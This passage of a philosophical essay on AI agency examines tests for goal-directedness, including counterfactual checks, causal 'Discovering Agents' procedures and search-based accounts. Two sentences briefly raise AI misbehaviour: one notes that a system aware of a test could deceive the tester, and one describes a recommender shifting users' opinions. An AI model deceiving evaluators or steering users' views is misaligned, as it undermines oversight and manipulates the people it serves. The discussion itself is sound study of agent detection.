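Richard Taylor (not Charles Taylor, who defined teleological explanation) thought the definitions in the 1943 essay were too broad. The essay defines behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), Taylor pointed out that a still object "behaves" on this definition if other things move around it. Dennett's lectern, for example, would count as behaving when someone walks past it.

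He also observed that the essay never defines "correlation". In ordinary usage, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. On that reading, a goal is any final condition in which an object stands in a definite relationship to something else, as a rock at the bottom of a bowl does. Even his restatement of negative feedback fits the rock. In his version, the effects of an object's behavior act back on it indirectly and oppose that behavior. When the rock rolls past the bottom, its own movement carries it onto a slope that slows it down. One could dispute whether this is indirect enough, but then ruling out the rock would depend mostly on what "indirectly" means.

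In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener asked a critic of their earlier paper to imagine a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human or a mechanism was driving. This is a good answer to someone who thinks that no machine can have a purpose. It doesn't help with the rock, because it defends the purposes of machines that track a target without explaining why the rock isn't one of them.

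Taylor argued that nobody can say what an inanimate thing's goal is without tacitly bringing in human purposes, since any state that results could count as the goal. His own account of purpose uses belief and desire in a broad sense. For example, a man whose chair collapses believed that it would hold him, even if he had not thought about it. Such an account excludes the rock but, unless torpedoes have beliefs, it would also exclude the torpedo.

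### Many routes to one end

Another approach is to look at how many ways the system can reach its goal. In Bedau's summary of Nagel, behaviour is *plastic* if the system can reach the goal along alternative paths or from different starting points. It is *persistent* if the system adjusts, within limits, to things that threaten to keep it from the goal. The mammalian system that keeps the blood at about 90% water has both properties. When an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it.

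Bedau's marble has both properties too. It reaches the bottom from many starting points, and if someone deflects it, it still gets there from its new position. According to Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel denied that the knee-jerk reflex is goal-directed because it lacks persistence. The marble therefore passes a test that the reflex fails, though one might have expected a reaction of a living nervous system to pass more easily.

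In the 1950s, R. B. Braithwaite and G. Sommerhoff tried to make the idea more exact. In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), Braithwaite treated behaviour as more plastic the wider the range of circumstances in which the system would reach its goal. The marble does well by this measure, since it reaches the bottom from every point in the bowl. In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Sommerhoff required a match between what the system does and what its surroundings do. An anti-aircraft gun points to where the aircraft will be, and if the aircraft had taken another course, the gun would have pointed elsewhere and still hit it. This requirement is more demanding if we insist that the system could have failed to match its surroundings, as a gun does when it points the wrong way. The marble can't fail in this way because it can't roll up a slope.

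The definition of plasticity requires either different starting points or alternative paths to the same end. The marble can reach the bottom from different starting points, but it has only one path from each. William James described a test for alternative paths in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and stay there. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds a way round. For James, Romeo varies his path to reach a fixed end, while the filings follow a fixed path that may or may not reach the end.

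If we glue a straight fence across the side of the bowl, the rock stops against it like the filings against the card. It will also stop in a dent halfway down. So if its goal is to be at the bottom, it fails James's test. Changing the goal to "be lower than everywhere nearby", which the rock achieves in the dent, would be fitting the goal to the response.

Water does better than the rock, since a stream that meets a stone flows round it and continues downhill. It can even get past a dam, because the water arriving behind it raises the level until it spills over. So getting round an obstacle can't be sufficient. A stone in a stream doesn't test whether the system will move away from its goal in order to reach it, as Romeo does if he walks back from the wall to fetch a ladder. No drop of water climbs a bank on its own to reach lower ground on the other side. Barta noted this limit for water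 in a basin.

A chess engine passes this stricter test when it gives up its queen to force checkmate. But many simpler systems that seem to pursue a goal would fail. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe an amoeba that merely follows the source it reacts to, with no sign that it extrapolates the source's path. Such an animal would presumably press against a barrier as the filings do. A thermostat cannot make a detour either. If someone leaves a window open, it can only run the furnace longer.

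### Independent variables

Building on Sommerhoff, Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring the variables that control a goal-directed process to be independent, rather than by requiring detours. Within limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Suppes (1980), in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, lists independence with plasticity and persistence as Nagel's three requirements. The general laws of nature would allow the kidneys to remove water at any rate, whatever its concentration in the blood. In a given pendulum, however, gravity and the bob's angle fix the force that returns it to rest, so a bob hanging at 10 degrees cannot have the force it would have at 20 degrees.

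Bedau objects that Nagel does not make clear which variables must be independent, and argues that every way of specifying them has counterexamples. If any two independent variables are enough, the condition excludes the marble and an ideal pendulum. But it includes a pendulum hanging from a rubber band, whose length changes with temperature, and one hanging from a drifting balloon, where gravity changes with altitude. Bedau thinks most real pendulums would pass, since air resistance and other independent factors affect them. A marble in a bowl rocking on a pond would also pass.

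One might require that the forces restoring the system be independent of each other, as the kidneys and muscles are. A steel bob above a magnet would meet this requirement, since gravity and magnetism both pull it back. Requiring coordination as well would exclude the bob, but it would also exclude Nagel's own example, because the kidneys and muscles each respond directly to the concentration of water and don't coordinate with each other.

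The reading closest to Nagel's remarks about the pendulum requires the disturbance to be independent of the force that corrects it. This excludes all the pendulums discussed so far, but it also excludes most systems that clearly pursue a goal, because a working regulator matches its correction to the disturbance. Kidneys, for example, could not regulate the water in an animal's body if their response did not depend on how much the animal had drunk.

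Nagel therefore made an exception for any match that the system itself brings about. His example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that controls the speed of a steam engine. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the match between them comes from the way someone assembled the machine. Bedau replies that shattering the bowl has the same effect on the marble. Its displacement no longer produces a force towards the old resting place, so the match between displacement and force also came from the structure of the system.

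This reply seems right to me only about the word "structure". The bowl's shape and the governor's linkage both connect a disturbance to a correction, and both can be changed.

The two cases still differ, because the engine and governor both keep running when disconnected, whereas a shattered bowl is no longer a bowl. But this difference is in how well the parts survive separation, which has no obvious connection with goals.

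Whether the variables are independent also depends on how one describes the system. If they are the rock's displacement and the force on it, the laws of mechanics connect them. If they are someone's push on the rock and the shape a potter gave the bowl, any push is compatible with any shape, and the rock passes. Suppes notes that Nagel took independence to mean the absence of a connection through *known* laws of nature, and accepted that it is therefore relative to what is known. In 1961 Nagel had already remarked that before Newton people regarded even falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, because they thought each had a natural place to reach. He left open whether the distinction always has an objective basis. But if a falling rock can stop counting as goal-directed because physics has improved, the same might happen to the kidneys as physiology improves.

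A last repair requires the causal link between disturbance and correction to be neither simple nor direct. Bedau answers with a pendulum that hangs by a rubber band from another pendulum, above an electromagnet. A distant waterfall powers the electromagnet, and the rubber band's temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal link is now complex and indirect, but the pendulum is no more goal-directed than before.

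### Targets, basins and recovery

Alex Flint, who works on the theory of agents and optimisation, defined an *optimizing system* without requiring a separate agent. Such a system tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. Mathematicians who study dynamical systems call such a target set an attractor.

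One of his examples is a program that calculates the square root of 2. It measures the error of its current estimate x as (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2, and repeatedly takes a small step down the slope of that function. The slope is 4x(x² − 2), which is −4 at x = 1. With a step size of 0.001, the estimate rises from 1 to 1.004 and keeps rising until it settles near 1.41421. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, and the estimate drops to 2.916 and keeps falling until it settles at the same answer.

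A ball on a track shaped like that function would behave in much the same way, and the program shares some of the ball's limits. If someone overwrites the estimate with −1, the program settles at −√2, the bottom of a second valley. If the estimate is set to 0, where the slope is zero, the program stays there.

Flint classes a ball in a valley as an optimizing system. The basin is the whole valley, the target is the bottom, and the ball recovers from changes to its position or speed. It does not recover if someone turns it into a cube or puts a barrier in its way. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the ball and robot together recover from more kinds of disturbance. Flint thinks the ball and the robot differ only in degree. Bedau would disagree, since he thinks no increase in complexity can give a pendulum a goal.

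The definition does limit the trivialisation problem. A nudged satellite does not tend to return to its old orbit, and a pushed lectern stays in its new place, so neither has its former position as a target. "Move as gravitation requires" cannot be a target either, because the target set must be smaller than the basin, and a planet moves that way in every configuration. The sixth step of the argument is therefore too strong, but the fourth still stands.

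Flint considers a tree an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent, and he suggests that *retargetability* may be closer to agency. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the ball somewhere else, while a microscopic change to a ball in a valley generally won't make it roll to a different place. To make a tree grow differently shaped leaves, someone would have to change the genes in all its cells. Requiring retargetability rules out the rock, but it would not rule out a bowl with an electromagnet under each side and a small switch that sends the current to one or the other.

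The agent foundations group Dovetail is less troubled by such cases. Its *Defining optimization* acknowledges that most definitions would count any trajectory towards an attractor as optimisation, but calls these cases "boring", since people care about optimisation because it is unusual, surprising or impressive. Elsewhere, Dovetail distinguishes agents from a ball rolling into a valley by saying that agents are "trying" to bring about the change. This is the distinction people want to draw, but "trying" needs as much explanation as "goal-oriented".

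Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also treat goals as attractors, though temporary ones. They add that the system must start the action in relation to the goal, adjust it along the way, and stop because it has succeeded or given up. These requirements exclude the rock for a plausible reason, since it starts to roll because someone lets go and stops because friction has used up its energy. But they might also exclude the regulation of water in the blood, which has no natural end while the animal lives.

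### Benefit, and the price of each condition

Bedau concludes that the marble lacks a beneficiary. If a marble-like object rolled in a bowl-like organ that kept an animal balanced, or if people used a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface was stable, the rolling would be the same. But it would then belong to a goal-directed system, because it would be good for the animal or useful to the people. Bedau treats benefit as a necessary condition but not a sufficient one, and allows that the condition may be met if someone only believed or intended that the behaviour would be of value. Keeping something in existence does not always benefit it. Flowing water sustains the whirlpool in a draining bath, but the whirlpool has no interests for the water to serve.

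If Bedau is right, a test that looks only at reactions can't solve the problem, because the useful marble and the useless one react identically. But the marble in the balance organ meets his condition by contributing to the animal's goal, and nobody would call it an agent. So benefit may explain why a part has a function without explaining which whole is the agent.

The conditions differ in what else they exclude, and in how small a change to the rock or the pendulum gets round them:

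| Condition | Excludes the rock? | What else it excludes | A similar system that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system supplies its own energy | Yes | A soaring bird | A pendulum with a battery and an electromagnet |
| The error controls the response | No | A clock | The rock itself |
| A separate signal reports the error | Yes | A snake's strike, once it has begun | None of the pendulums |
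| Many starting points, and recovery from a push | No | The knee-jerk reflex, a satellite | The rock itself |
| Detours that first lead away from the goal | Yes | Thermostats, probably amoebas | None of the pendulums |
| At least two independent variables | Yes | An ideal pendulum | A marble in a floating bowl |
| Disturbance independent of correction | Yes | Most working regulators | None of the pendulums |
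| A tiny change gives a new target | Yes | Trees, for the most part | A bowl with two switched magnets |
| Something benefits | Yes, unless someone uses it | A whirlpool in a bath | A marble that people use as a level |

Requiring a separate signal has the fewest drawbacks. It excludes a snake's strike in mid-movement, which Rosenblueth and colleagues say is too fast for the snake to correct by sight. But the snake saw the frog before it struck, so a version that also counts earlier signals would include the strike. The remaining drawback is that thermostats pass, though whether a thermostat is an agent is a separate question. Requiring detours would exclude both thermostats and the rock, but it would also exclude simple animals that many biologists would want to keep.

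## What the system would do if the facts about its goal changed

Suppose that people who ask for advice start doing the opposite of what their adviser tells them. *What is an agent?*, an article on the AI safety website AISafety.info, uses this case to illustrate one way of identifying agents. An adviser that isn't an agent will go on giving the same advice, while an agent with the goal of making people successful will start giving the opposite advice. This is a *counterfactual test*, which checks whether an otherwise unchanged system adjusts its behaviour when its actions lead to different results.

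A system can give good advice for years even if it would not adjust when the facts about its goal changed. For example, a program might tell people to take an umbrella if the forecast is rain and to leave it at home otherwise. While people follow the advice they stay dry, and nobody could tell from the results whether the program has the goal of keeping them dry or only a rule about forecasts. If they start doing the opposite of what it says, a program with only the rule will keep giving the same advice, and they will get wet when it rains. A program with the goal would now tell them to leave the umbrella at home when the forecast is rain. The forecast is the same kind of input as before, and only the effect of the advice has changed. Bennett's experiment with the leopard is similar, since the experimenter changes which movement gets the animal away.

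An adviser that fails the test may still be an agent. It may not have noticed what people do with its advice, or it may have a different goal. Someone who cares more about telling the truth than about keeping clients dry will go on recommending umbrellas. So failure is evidence that the adviser lacks a particular goal, but only weak evidence that it isn't an agent. An agent may also respond without reversing its advice, for example by buying everyone a raincoat. An earlier wording of *What is an agent?* allowed for this by describing an agent that looks for "other ways of achieving that goal".

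### The Intentional Agency Experiment

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel turned the test into a procedure with several rounds. He imagines a sceptic who grants that ants seek sugar and rocks fall, but sees no intrinsic difference between the goal of eating sweets and that of minimising gravitational energy. He answers that whether a system has an intention depends on what it would do in a series of hypothetical situations.

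The experiment needs a causal model W, which is a set of variables with arrows that run from causes to effects and never in a circle. R is the system under test, which he pictures as a little robot with a list of possible actions. G is the goal, stated as a value of one variable in W. The experiment then goes as follows:

1. The experimenter works out which action on the list makes G most likely, which is the action a with the highest P(G|do(a)). The "do" means that R carries out the action, as opposed to someone merely observing it.
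2. R chooses an action A. If A isn't the best one, R does not have the goal G and the experiment ends.
3. If A is the best one, the experimenter tells R that P(G|A) = 0, so that G has no chance of coming about if R does A, and offers R another choice.
4. If R now picks the best of the remaining actions, the experimenter tells it that this one won't work either, and so on. R earns more agency with each round.

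Suppose an ant can reach some sugar by three routes, with chances of success of 90%, 60% and 20%. If its goal is to reach the sugar, it should take the 90% route, and switch to the 60% route once the first is hopeless. An ant that picked routes at random would get both choices right one time in six. With five routes, it would get every choice right only one time in 120, so a test with more rounds is harder to pass by luck. Gietelink Oldenziel treats agency as a continuum. A rock has no possible actions, an ant might pass some of the rounds, and people pass more.

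R is supposed to learn that P(G|A) = 0 without changing anything else in its picture of the world. He suggests imagining that R carries out A but an omnipotent being prevents G at the last possible moment. We can't explain that to an ant, so in practice we would put an obstacle in its way. If the ant gets past the obstacle and reaches the sugar, he doesn't count this as choosing a different action, because the obstacle simply failed to make the route hopeless. He also accepts that a system would defeat the experiment if it knew about the test and wanted to deceive the tester. A system might also choose badly because it lacks knowledge or time, so he suggests accepting choices that are close to the best.

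Vaniver, who commented on the proposal, objected that it takes the list of actions as given. The experiment shows which actions a system takes and whether they fit a goal, but not which other actions it could have taken. So it can't distinguish a rock that could float or roll, and decides to roll, from a rock that can only roll. Vaniver thought we settle such questions with physics instead. We look at the rock, see nothing that could make it float, and infer that it didn't have that option.

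Gietelink Oldenziel replied that talk of actions makes sense only within a coarse-grained model, one that leaves out most of the physical detail. A rock has no actions, but in a suitably deterministic model a person has none either. Unpredictability doesn't give a system actions, since a rock balanced on a mountain peak may fall either way and he wouldn't call these two possible actions. He thinks a system has actions if we can present it with a hypothetical situation and get back what it would do. We can't do this with a rock, and he admits we can't do it directly with an ant. Vaniver noted that a thermostat would then have no actions either, even though it reacts to more than a rock does.

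The reply explains why the rock is excluded from the experiment. But it requires deciding beforehand whether R can take in hypothetical information, which is a large part of what we wanted to find out. Vaniver's pair of rocks is less of a problem than it looks. If the first rock rolls because rolling gets it to the bottom, it should float when only floating would get it there. If it doesn't float even then, nothing in its behaviour supports the claim that it decided to roll.

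### Changing the facts and watching the policy

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, replace the conversation with causal experiments. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A definition based only on what a system actually does could wrongly count this rock as an agent. Kenton and colleagues also doubt that Flint's idea of retargetability can distinguish the agent from its surroundings, because changing almost any part of a system changes the outcome.

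Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It heads left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.3. The better direction depends on both numbers:

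| p | q | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance if it heads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A mouse with the rule "head for the side where the cheese usually is" would do well in the first and third rows and badly in the other two, where the ice usually carries it the wrong way. Only a mouse whose policy changes with both facts does well in all four rows.

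To represent this, Kenton and colleagues draw a graph with two layers. In the lower layer, which covers a single trial, the mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. The upper layer has a *mechanism* for each event, meaning the rule by which the event depends on its causes. The mechanism of the choice is the mouse's policy, the mechanism of the position is p, and the mechanism of getting the cheese is q. Researchers who build causal models usually assume that mechanisms are independent of each other. For example, the law that relates temperature to altitude stays the same whether a country is flat or mountainous. But in the mouse's case, arrows run from p and q to the policy.

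As with Charles Taylor's law, nothing in the future acts on the past here, even though these arrows seem to point backwards in time because the cheese comes after the choice. A change to a mechanism lasts through all of the mouse's many trials, so the mouse can learn about it and adjust before the experimenter measures its settled policy. If someone then moves the cheese in a single trial, the mouse has no way of knowing, so its failure to adapt is no evidence against its having the goal.

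The detection procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the variables to include, and a mechanism for each.
2. Hold everything fixed except two of them, vary one and see whether the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow between them. Repeat this for every pair, in both directions.
3. Take each arrow that runs from the mechanism of one variable, such as the cheese, to the mechanism of another, such as the choice. Cut the cheese off from anything it affects further on. If the policy still responds to changes in q, the cheese matters for its own sake. Call this the *own-sake check*.
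4. Cut the choice off from everything it affects. If the policy stops responding to q, it was responding because of what the choice could achieve. Call this the *futility check*.
5. If an arrow passes both checks, label the variable it comes from a goal and the variable it runs to a decision. Decisions and goals that these arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The arrow from the cheese passes both checks. The cheese affects nothing else in this model, so there is nothing to cut, and a mouse whose choices didn't affect its position would have no reason to keep track of the cheese. The arrow from the ice fails the own-sake check because the mouse's position is only a means to the cheese. If the mouse were as likely to get cheese in one square as in another, it would stop adapting to how slippery the floor is.

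The same procedure can distinguish an aim from a side effect. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content and can shift users' opinions. To remove any incentive to shift them, earlier researchers had proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for real clicks. But if engineers built that model from past data about users, a change in how people react to recommended content would change the predictions and therefore the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, in this case, the system influences people's opinions in a goal-directed way. If the predictions come from some other source, this dependence may disappear.

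Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure returns the correct graph under five assumptions. For instance, they assume that agents always choose the best policy, and that the experimenter can make every change the procedure needs in a way the agents can respond to. They also note that the procedure wrongly counts a person and a robot with a shared goal as one agent, and misses an agent whose choices affect its own goal only through another agent's policy. The more important assumption for rocks is that only decisions have arrows that pass both checks. Because the theorem depends on this assumption, it can't show that a rock would fail the checks.

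### The rock under the futility check

If someone tilts the bowl so that its lowest point is on the other side of the rock, the rock rolls the other way. Its behaviour changes when the fact about its goal changes, so the rock passes a crude version of the counterfactual test.

A more careful experimenter would leave the slope under the rock alone and reshape the ground further on, so that rolling right leads only to a shallow dent and the lowest point lies to the left, beyond a small lip. The rock would still roll right. The futility check gives the same result, even if the experimenter can only tilt the bowl. Suppose someone catches the rock as soon as it moves and puts it at the bottom, whichever way it set off. Its direction no longer affects whether it reaches the goal, but it still sets off downhill and still reverses when the bowl tilts, so it responds to the slope whether or not the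 response achieves anything.

A chess engine can pass a comparable check. If White can force checkmate, saving Black's queen achieves nothing. An engine playing Black that compares moves only by the final result will then rate all its moves equally, so its choice will no longer depend on whether its queen is under threat.

However, the futility check is demanding. If someone disconnects a thermostat from the furnace, its switch still closes when the room cools. The dung beetle makes its plugging movements even when it has no ball to plug the nest. Even a person may go on pressing a disconnected lift button, though we excuse them because they would stop if they knew. Kenton and colleagues allow for this by requiring that agents be aware of the change. This raises the same worry as Bennett's notion of what an animal has registered, since one could explain away any failure as ignorance. Their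 repeated trials partly answer this worry, because a mouse that has run a thousand trials on reversed ice has had ample chance to discover the change, whereas a thermostat would behave the same way after any number of trials.

### Whose adaptation counts

Kenton and colleagues imagine that someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat won't adapt, so on their account it isn't an agent. But its designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They apply the same reasoning to programs that learn from rewards. Most of these programs won't adapt to a change in the effects of their actions once training is over and the policy is frozen, but retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy. They therefore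 count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy.

They see this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. It also answers the question that Grace's habits raised. A person who resolved to avoid a song would drop the resolution if the song started to do them good. A person who skips the song without thinking might also stop skipping it, once they notice. The person is an agent, even though the habit alone may be a mere reaction.

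But including the creation process lets back in things the test was meant to exclude. Suppose a plumber picks a rock to block the pipe. If the pipe had been wider, the plumber would have picked a larger rock, so the rock and plumber together adapt just as the thermostat and its designers do. Yet the rock could be identical to one that got into the pipe by chance. With both the thermostat and the rock, people who were already agents do the adapting, and the object contributes nothing to it.

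Evolution is harder to set aside in this way, because it involves no designer. Some fish populations in dark caves, where eyes no longer help them find food, have lost their eyes over many generations, though no individual fish made the adjustment. If we count a lineage's adaptation as the animal's own, almost every evolved reflex becomes goal-oriented, but if we don't, the dung beetle fails the test. Psychologists test an animal's own adaptation when they change the value of a reward and watch what the trained animal does. This seems the better test of whether that animal is an agent.

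### Which variables to include

A modeller can also leave out the designer accidentally. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, and the thermometer's construction determines whether its readings are correct. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the procedure labels the thermometer a decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If it leaves out the readings instead, the thermometer becomes the goal. Kenton and colleagues find each result reasonable in its context, and accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the choice of variables.

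*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) objects that we have to choose the variables before we can tell whether a system is the source of its own actions, and two plausible choices can give opposite answers about whether there is an agent at all. We also have to choose where to draw the boundary between the system and its environment, and for nearly all agents there are many plausible places to draw it.

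Whether a chess engine adapts can depend on what the model counts as its input. If the only input is which piece White moved, the rest of the position counts as a fact about what each reply would lead to. The engine's policy changes when that fact changes, so the engine adapts. If the input is the complete position, the engine has one fixed reply to each input, and only the rules of the game are left to vary. In losing chess, a variant in which players try to lose all their pieces, an ordinary engine would still protect its queen, because its programmers built in the usual rules. It would fail the test for the same reason as the thermostat. A program that reads the rules before each game would pass.

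Something similar holds for every system that learns. Its policy changes with experience, but a larger rule that takes past experience as part of its input may stay the same. Whether the system has changed its policy or applied one policy to new information depends on whether the modeller treats its memory as an input. MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton's procedure relies on someone labelling by hand which variables are mechanisms, and that it gives only a yes-or-no answer.

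They nevertheless see an advantage in it over their own measure, which scores how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour under normal conditions. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different places. A goal may also predict behaviour well only because it coincides with the real goal under those conditions. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might tell the two goals apart, since the real goal should still predict behaviour when conditions change.

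### Extensions and criticisms

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition as the basis for its concept of functional agency, which concerns what a system does and leaves open whether the system experiences anything.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends the approach to groups. It starts with an example from *Discovering Agents* of a learning program with two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. If someone changes what the actions lead to, the critic's policy changes, but the actor's does not as long as the critic's predictions stay fixed. Kenton's procedure therefore finds two agents, the critic, whose goal is accurate predictions, and the actor, whose goal is a high prediction. Neither has the goal of getting reward, although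 the program as a whole clearly seems to pursue it.

Kenton and colleagues had suggested that a simpler graph, with no critic and a single agent that pursues reward, was also accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this graph is a valid *abstraction* of the detailed one. Roughly, this means that any permitted change to the detailed model has a matching change to the simple model that leads to the same outcomes. So two modellers can choose different variables and reach different verdicts without either being wrong.

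The researchers also tested the idea in a simulation of five countries, with a total of 1,000 citizens who vote on how much pollution their country will produce. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with one goal. When the median vote decided, their total error was 0.142, compared with 1.248 for a forecast that ignored the changes. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the error was 5.077, slightly worse than the 4.645 of a constant forecast. A country that makes its decisions by lottery doesn't behave much like an agent, even though every citizen in the model is an agent. The simulation is a proof of concept, and the researchers chose simplicity over realism.

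The trivialisation problem also arises in their mathematics. If every outcome satisfies a system's goal equally well, whatever the system does is the best it could do, so anything is an agent with that goal. They therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy differs between at least two settings. They prove that, under a technical condition, a decision made up of parts whose policies never change cannot belong to a non-trivial agent. Grouping pawn movers together, for instance, would not produce a non-trivial agent.

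But requiring the policy to change isn't enough to exclude the rock. If the tilt of the bowl counts as part of the setting, the rule for which way the rock rolls changes with the setting, and any rule is optimal for a goal that every outcome satisfies. Taken literally, the definition therefore counts the rock as a non-trivial agent. To exclude it, the definition also needs something like the futility check or a restriction on which goals are allowed.

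A different criticism is that all these tests are external. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) lists Kenton and colleagues among those who model agents from the outside. It argues that an approach that predicts behaviour without giving beliefs and desires a causal role cannot explain scientifically how mental processes work. It also warns of a regress if a system needs an external agent to define what separates it from its surroundings.

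The first point is fair, but the counterfactual test is meant to identify agents, and one can identify something without explaining how it works. The test may also reveal more about a system's internal workings than that point suggests. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) cites a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt that a system able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of the world. If so, passing the test across a wide range of changes is evidence that a system has such a model, though a few well-chosen rules could be enough to pass it once or twice.

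### Wright's condition and the stick in the stream

The philosopher Larry Wright had put a similar idea into a definition in the 1970s. On his account, a system does B for the sake of G when:

1. B tends to bring about G.
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The rock that got into the pipe by chance meets only the first condition. It stops the water, but that isn't why it is there. Wright's definition is more flexible than Charles Taylor's law, since the situation doesn't have to require B. The "because" can hold in several ways. A person may do B after thinking about its results, an animal may have learned that B works, or natural selection may have kept B because it worked for the animal's ancestors. The counterfactual test is a natural way to check for this connection. If B would have stopped once it no longer tended to bring about G, that tendency is probably part of why B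 occurs.

Bedau's counterexample is a stick that floats down a stream, brushes against a rock, and stays pinned there by the backwash it creates. Here B is creating the backwash and G is staying pinned to the rock. Creating the backwash tends to keep the stick pinned. The stick also keeps creating the backwash partly because the backwash keeps it pinned. Otherwise it would float away and the backwash would stop. So the stick meets both of Wright's conditions, but it doesn't create the backwash *in order to* stay by the rock.

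The stick also passes the simple counterfactual test. If the rock had a different shape, so that the backwash pushed the stick away, the stick would drift off and stop creating the backwash. Its behaviour therefore depends on the facts about its supposed goal. Bedau's diagnosis is the same as for the marble in the bowl, namely that staying against the rock does the stick no good.

The futility check also excludes the stick. If someone holds the stick against the rock by hand, the backwash no longer makes any difference to whether it stays, but the stick goes on creating backwash because of where it is. By contrast, someone paddling a canoe to stay beside the same rock can stop if a friend ties the canoe to it. The paddler will stop if staying there was the only reason for paddling, because the paddling depends on its effect in keeping the canoe there.

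Wright could not just add this check to his definition, because he wanted the definition to cover the functions of organs as well as the goals of animals. If a machine takes over a patient's circulation, the heart can keep beating even though its beats no longer move the patient's blood. The heart would fail the check, yet circulating blood is a standard example of a function. A criterion of agency can exclude hearts, since nobody thinks a heart is an agent. It is harder to accept excluding whole animals like the dung beetle, which plugs its nest because plugging worked for its ancestors, and can't stop when the ball is gone.

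## Whether it matters how the response is produced

The heart and the dung beetle repeat movements that natural selection fixed long ago, whereas a chess engine computes its moves during the game. None of the tests so far depends on that difference, since they all compare what a system does, or would do, in different situations. On a *behavioural* reading of the relational criterion, only the policy counts, so if two systems share a policy, either both are agents or neither is. On a *structural* reading, a reaction is goal-oriented only if a suitable process inside the system produces it. The usual candidate is *search*: generating alternatives, estimating their results and comparing them.

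### Could, would and should

Anna Salamon, whose question about "could" and "should" prompted Barta's planet, gave search a precise definition. Her *could/would/should algorithm* does three things:

1. It lists alternatives a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, labelled as actions that it *could* take.
2. It assigns each alternative a number U(aᵢ), labelled as the payoff it *would* get by taking that action.
3. It finds the alternative with the highest number and takes it.

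Suppose such a program plays Black after White's bishop reaches g5. It counts a queen as 9 pawns and a bishop as 3, which are the usual values. It adds 0.5 for advancing the a-pawn, because that suits its plans, and 0.2 for forcing the bishop to retreat. To keep the example short, it considers only four moves:

| Black's move | What follows | Payoff with the diagonal open | Payoff with a black pawn on e7 |
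|---|---|---|---|
| Advance the a-pawn | If the diagonal is open, White takes the queen and Black takes the bishop | 0.5 − 9 + 3 = −5.5 | 0.5 |
| Queen takes bishop | White's knight takes the queen | 3 − 9 = −6 | Not legal |
| Queen to d7 | No captures | 0 | 0 |
| f-pawn to f6 | The bishop retreats | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The program blocks the open diagonal with the f-pawn, but advances the a-pawn if a pawn is already on e7. Its reply changes because the threat changes the payoffs.

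However, Salamon points out that one can build such an algorithm around any made-up list of actions and payoffs. The pawn mover, for instance, could list every pawn that can advance, give the leftmost a payoff of 8, the next 7, and so on, and pick the highest. It would now be a could/would/should algorithm that makes exactly the same moves as before, but it would still merely react, because its payoffs have nothing to do with what happens after the move. So the structural reading also has to require that the payoffs estimate results. Salamon assumes that the payoffs real systems use have some such useful property and asks what it is.

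Her main puzzle is about determinism. If a program is bound to advance the f-pawn in a certain position, it can't move the queen instead. So when it works out what would happen if it moved the queen, it is calculating the consequences of something impossible. She rejects the idea that physics leaves several options open to a chooser, so she needs another account of what "would" means.

Several people who commented on her proposal thought the puzzle had an easy answer. While the program is comparing moves, it hasn't yet selected one. One commenter distinguished the true result of an action, F(x), from the program's model of that result, Fs(x). The program can compare values of Fs by running its model several times, which requires nothing impossible. In chess the model is easy to specify, because the rules determine the position after each move and the program can assume that the opponent will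 make the best reply.

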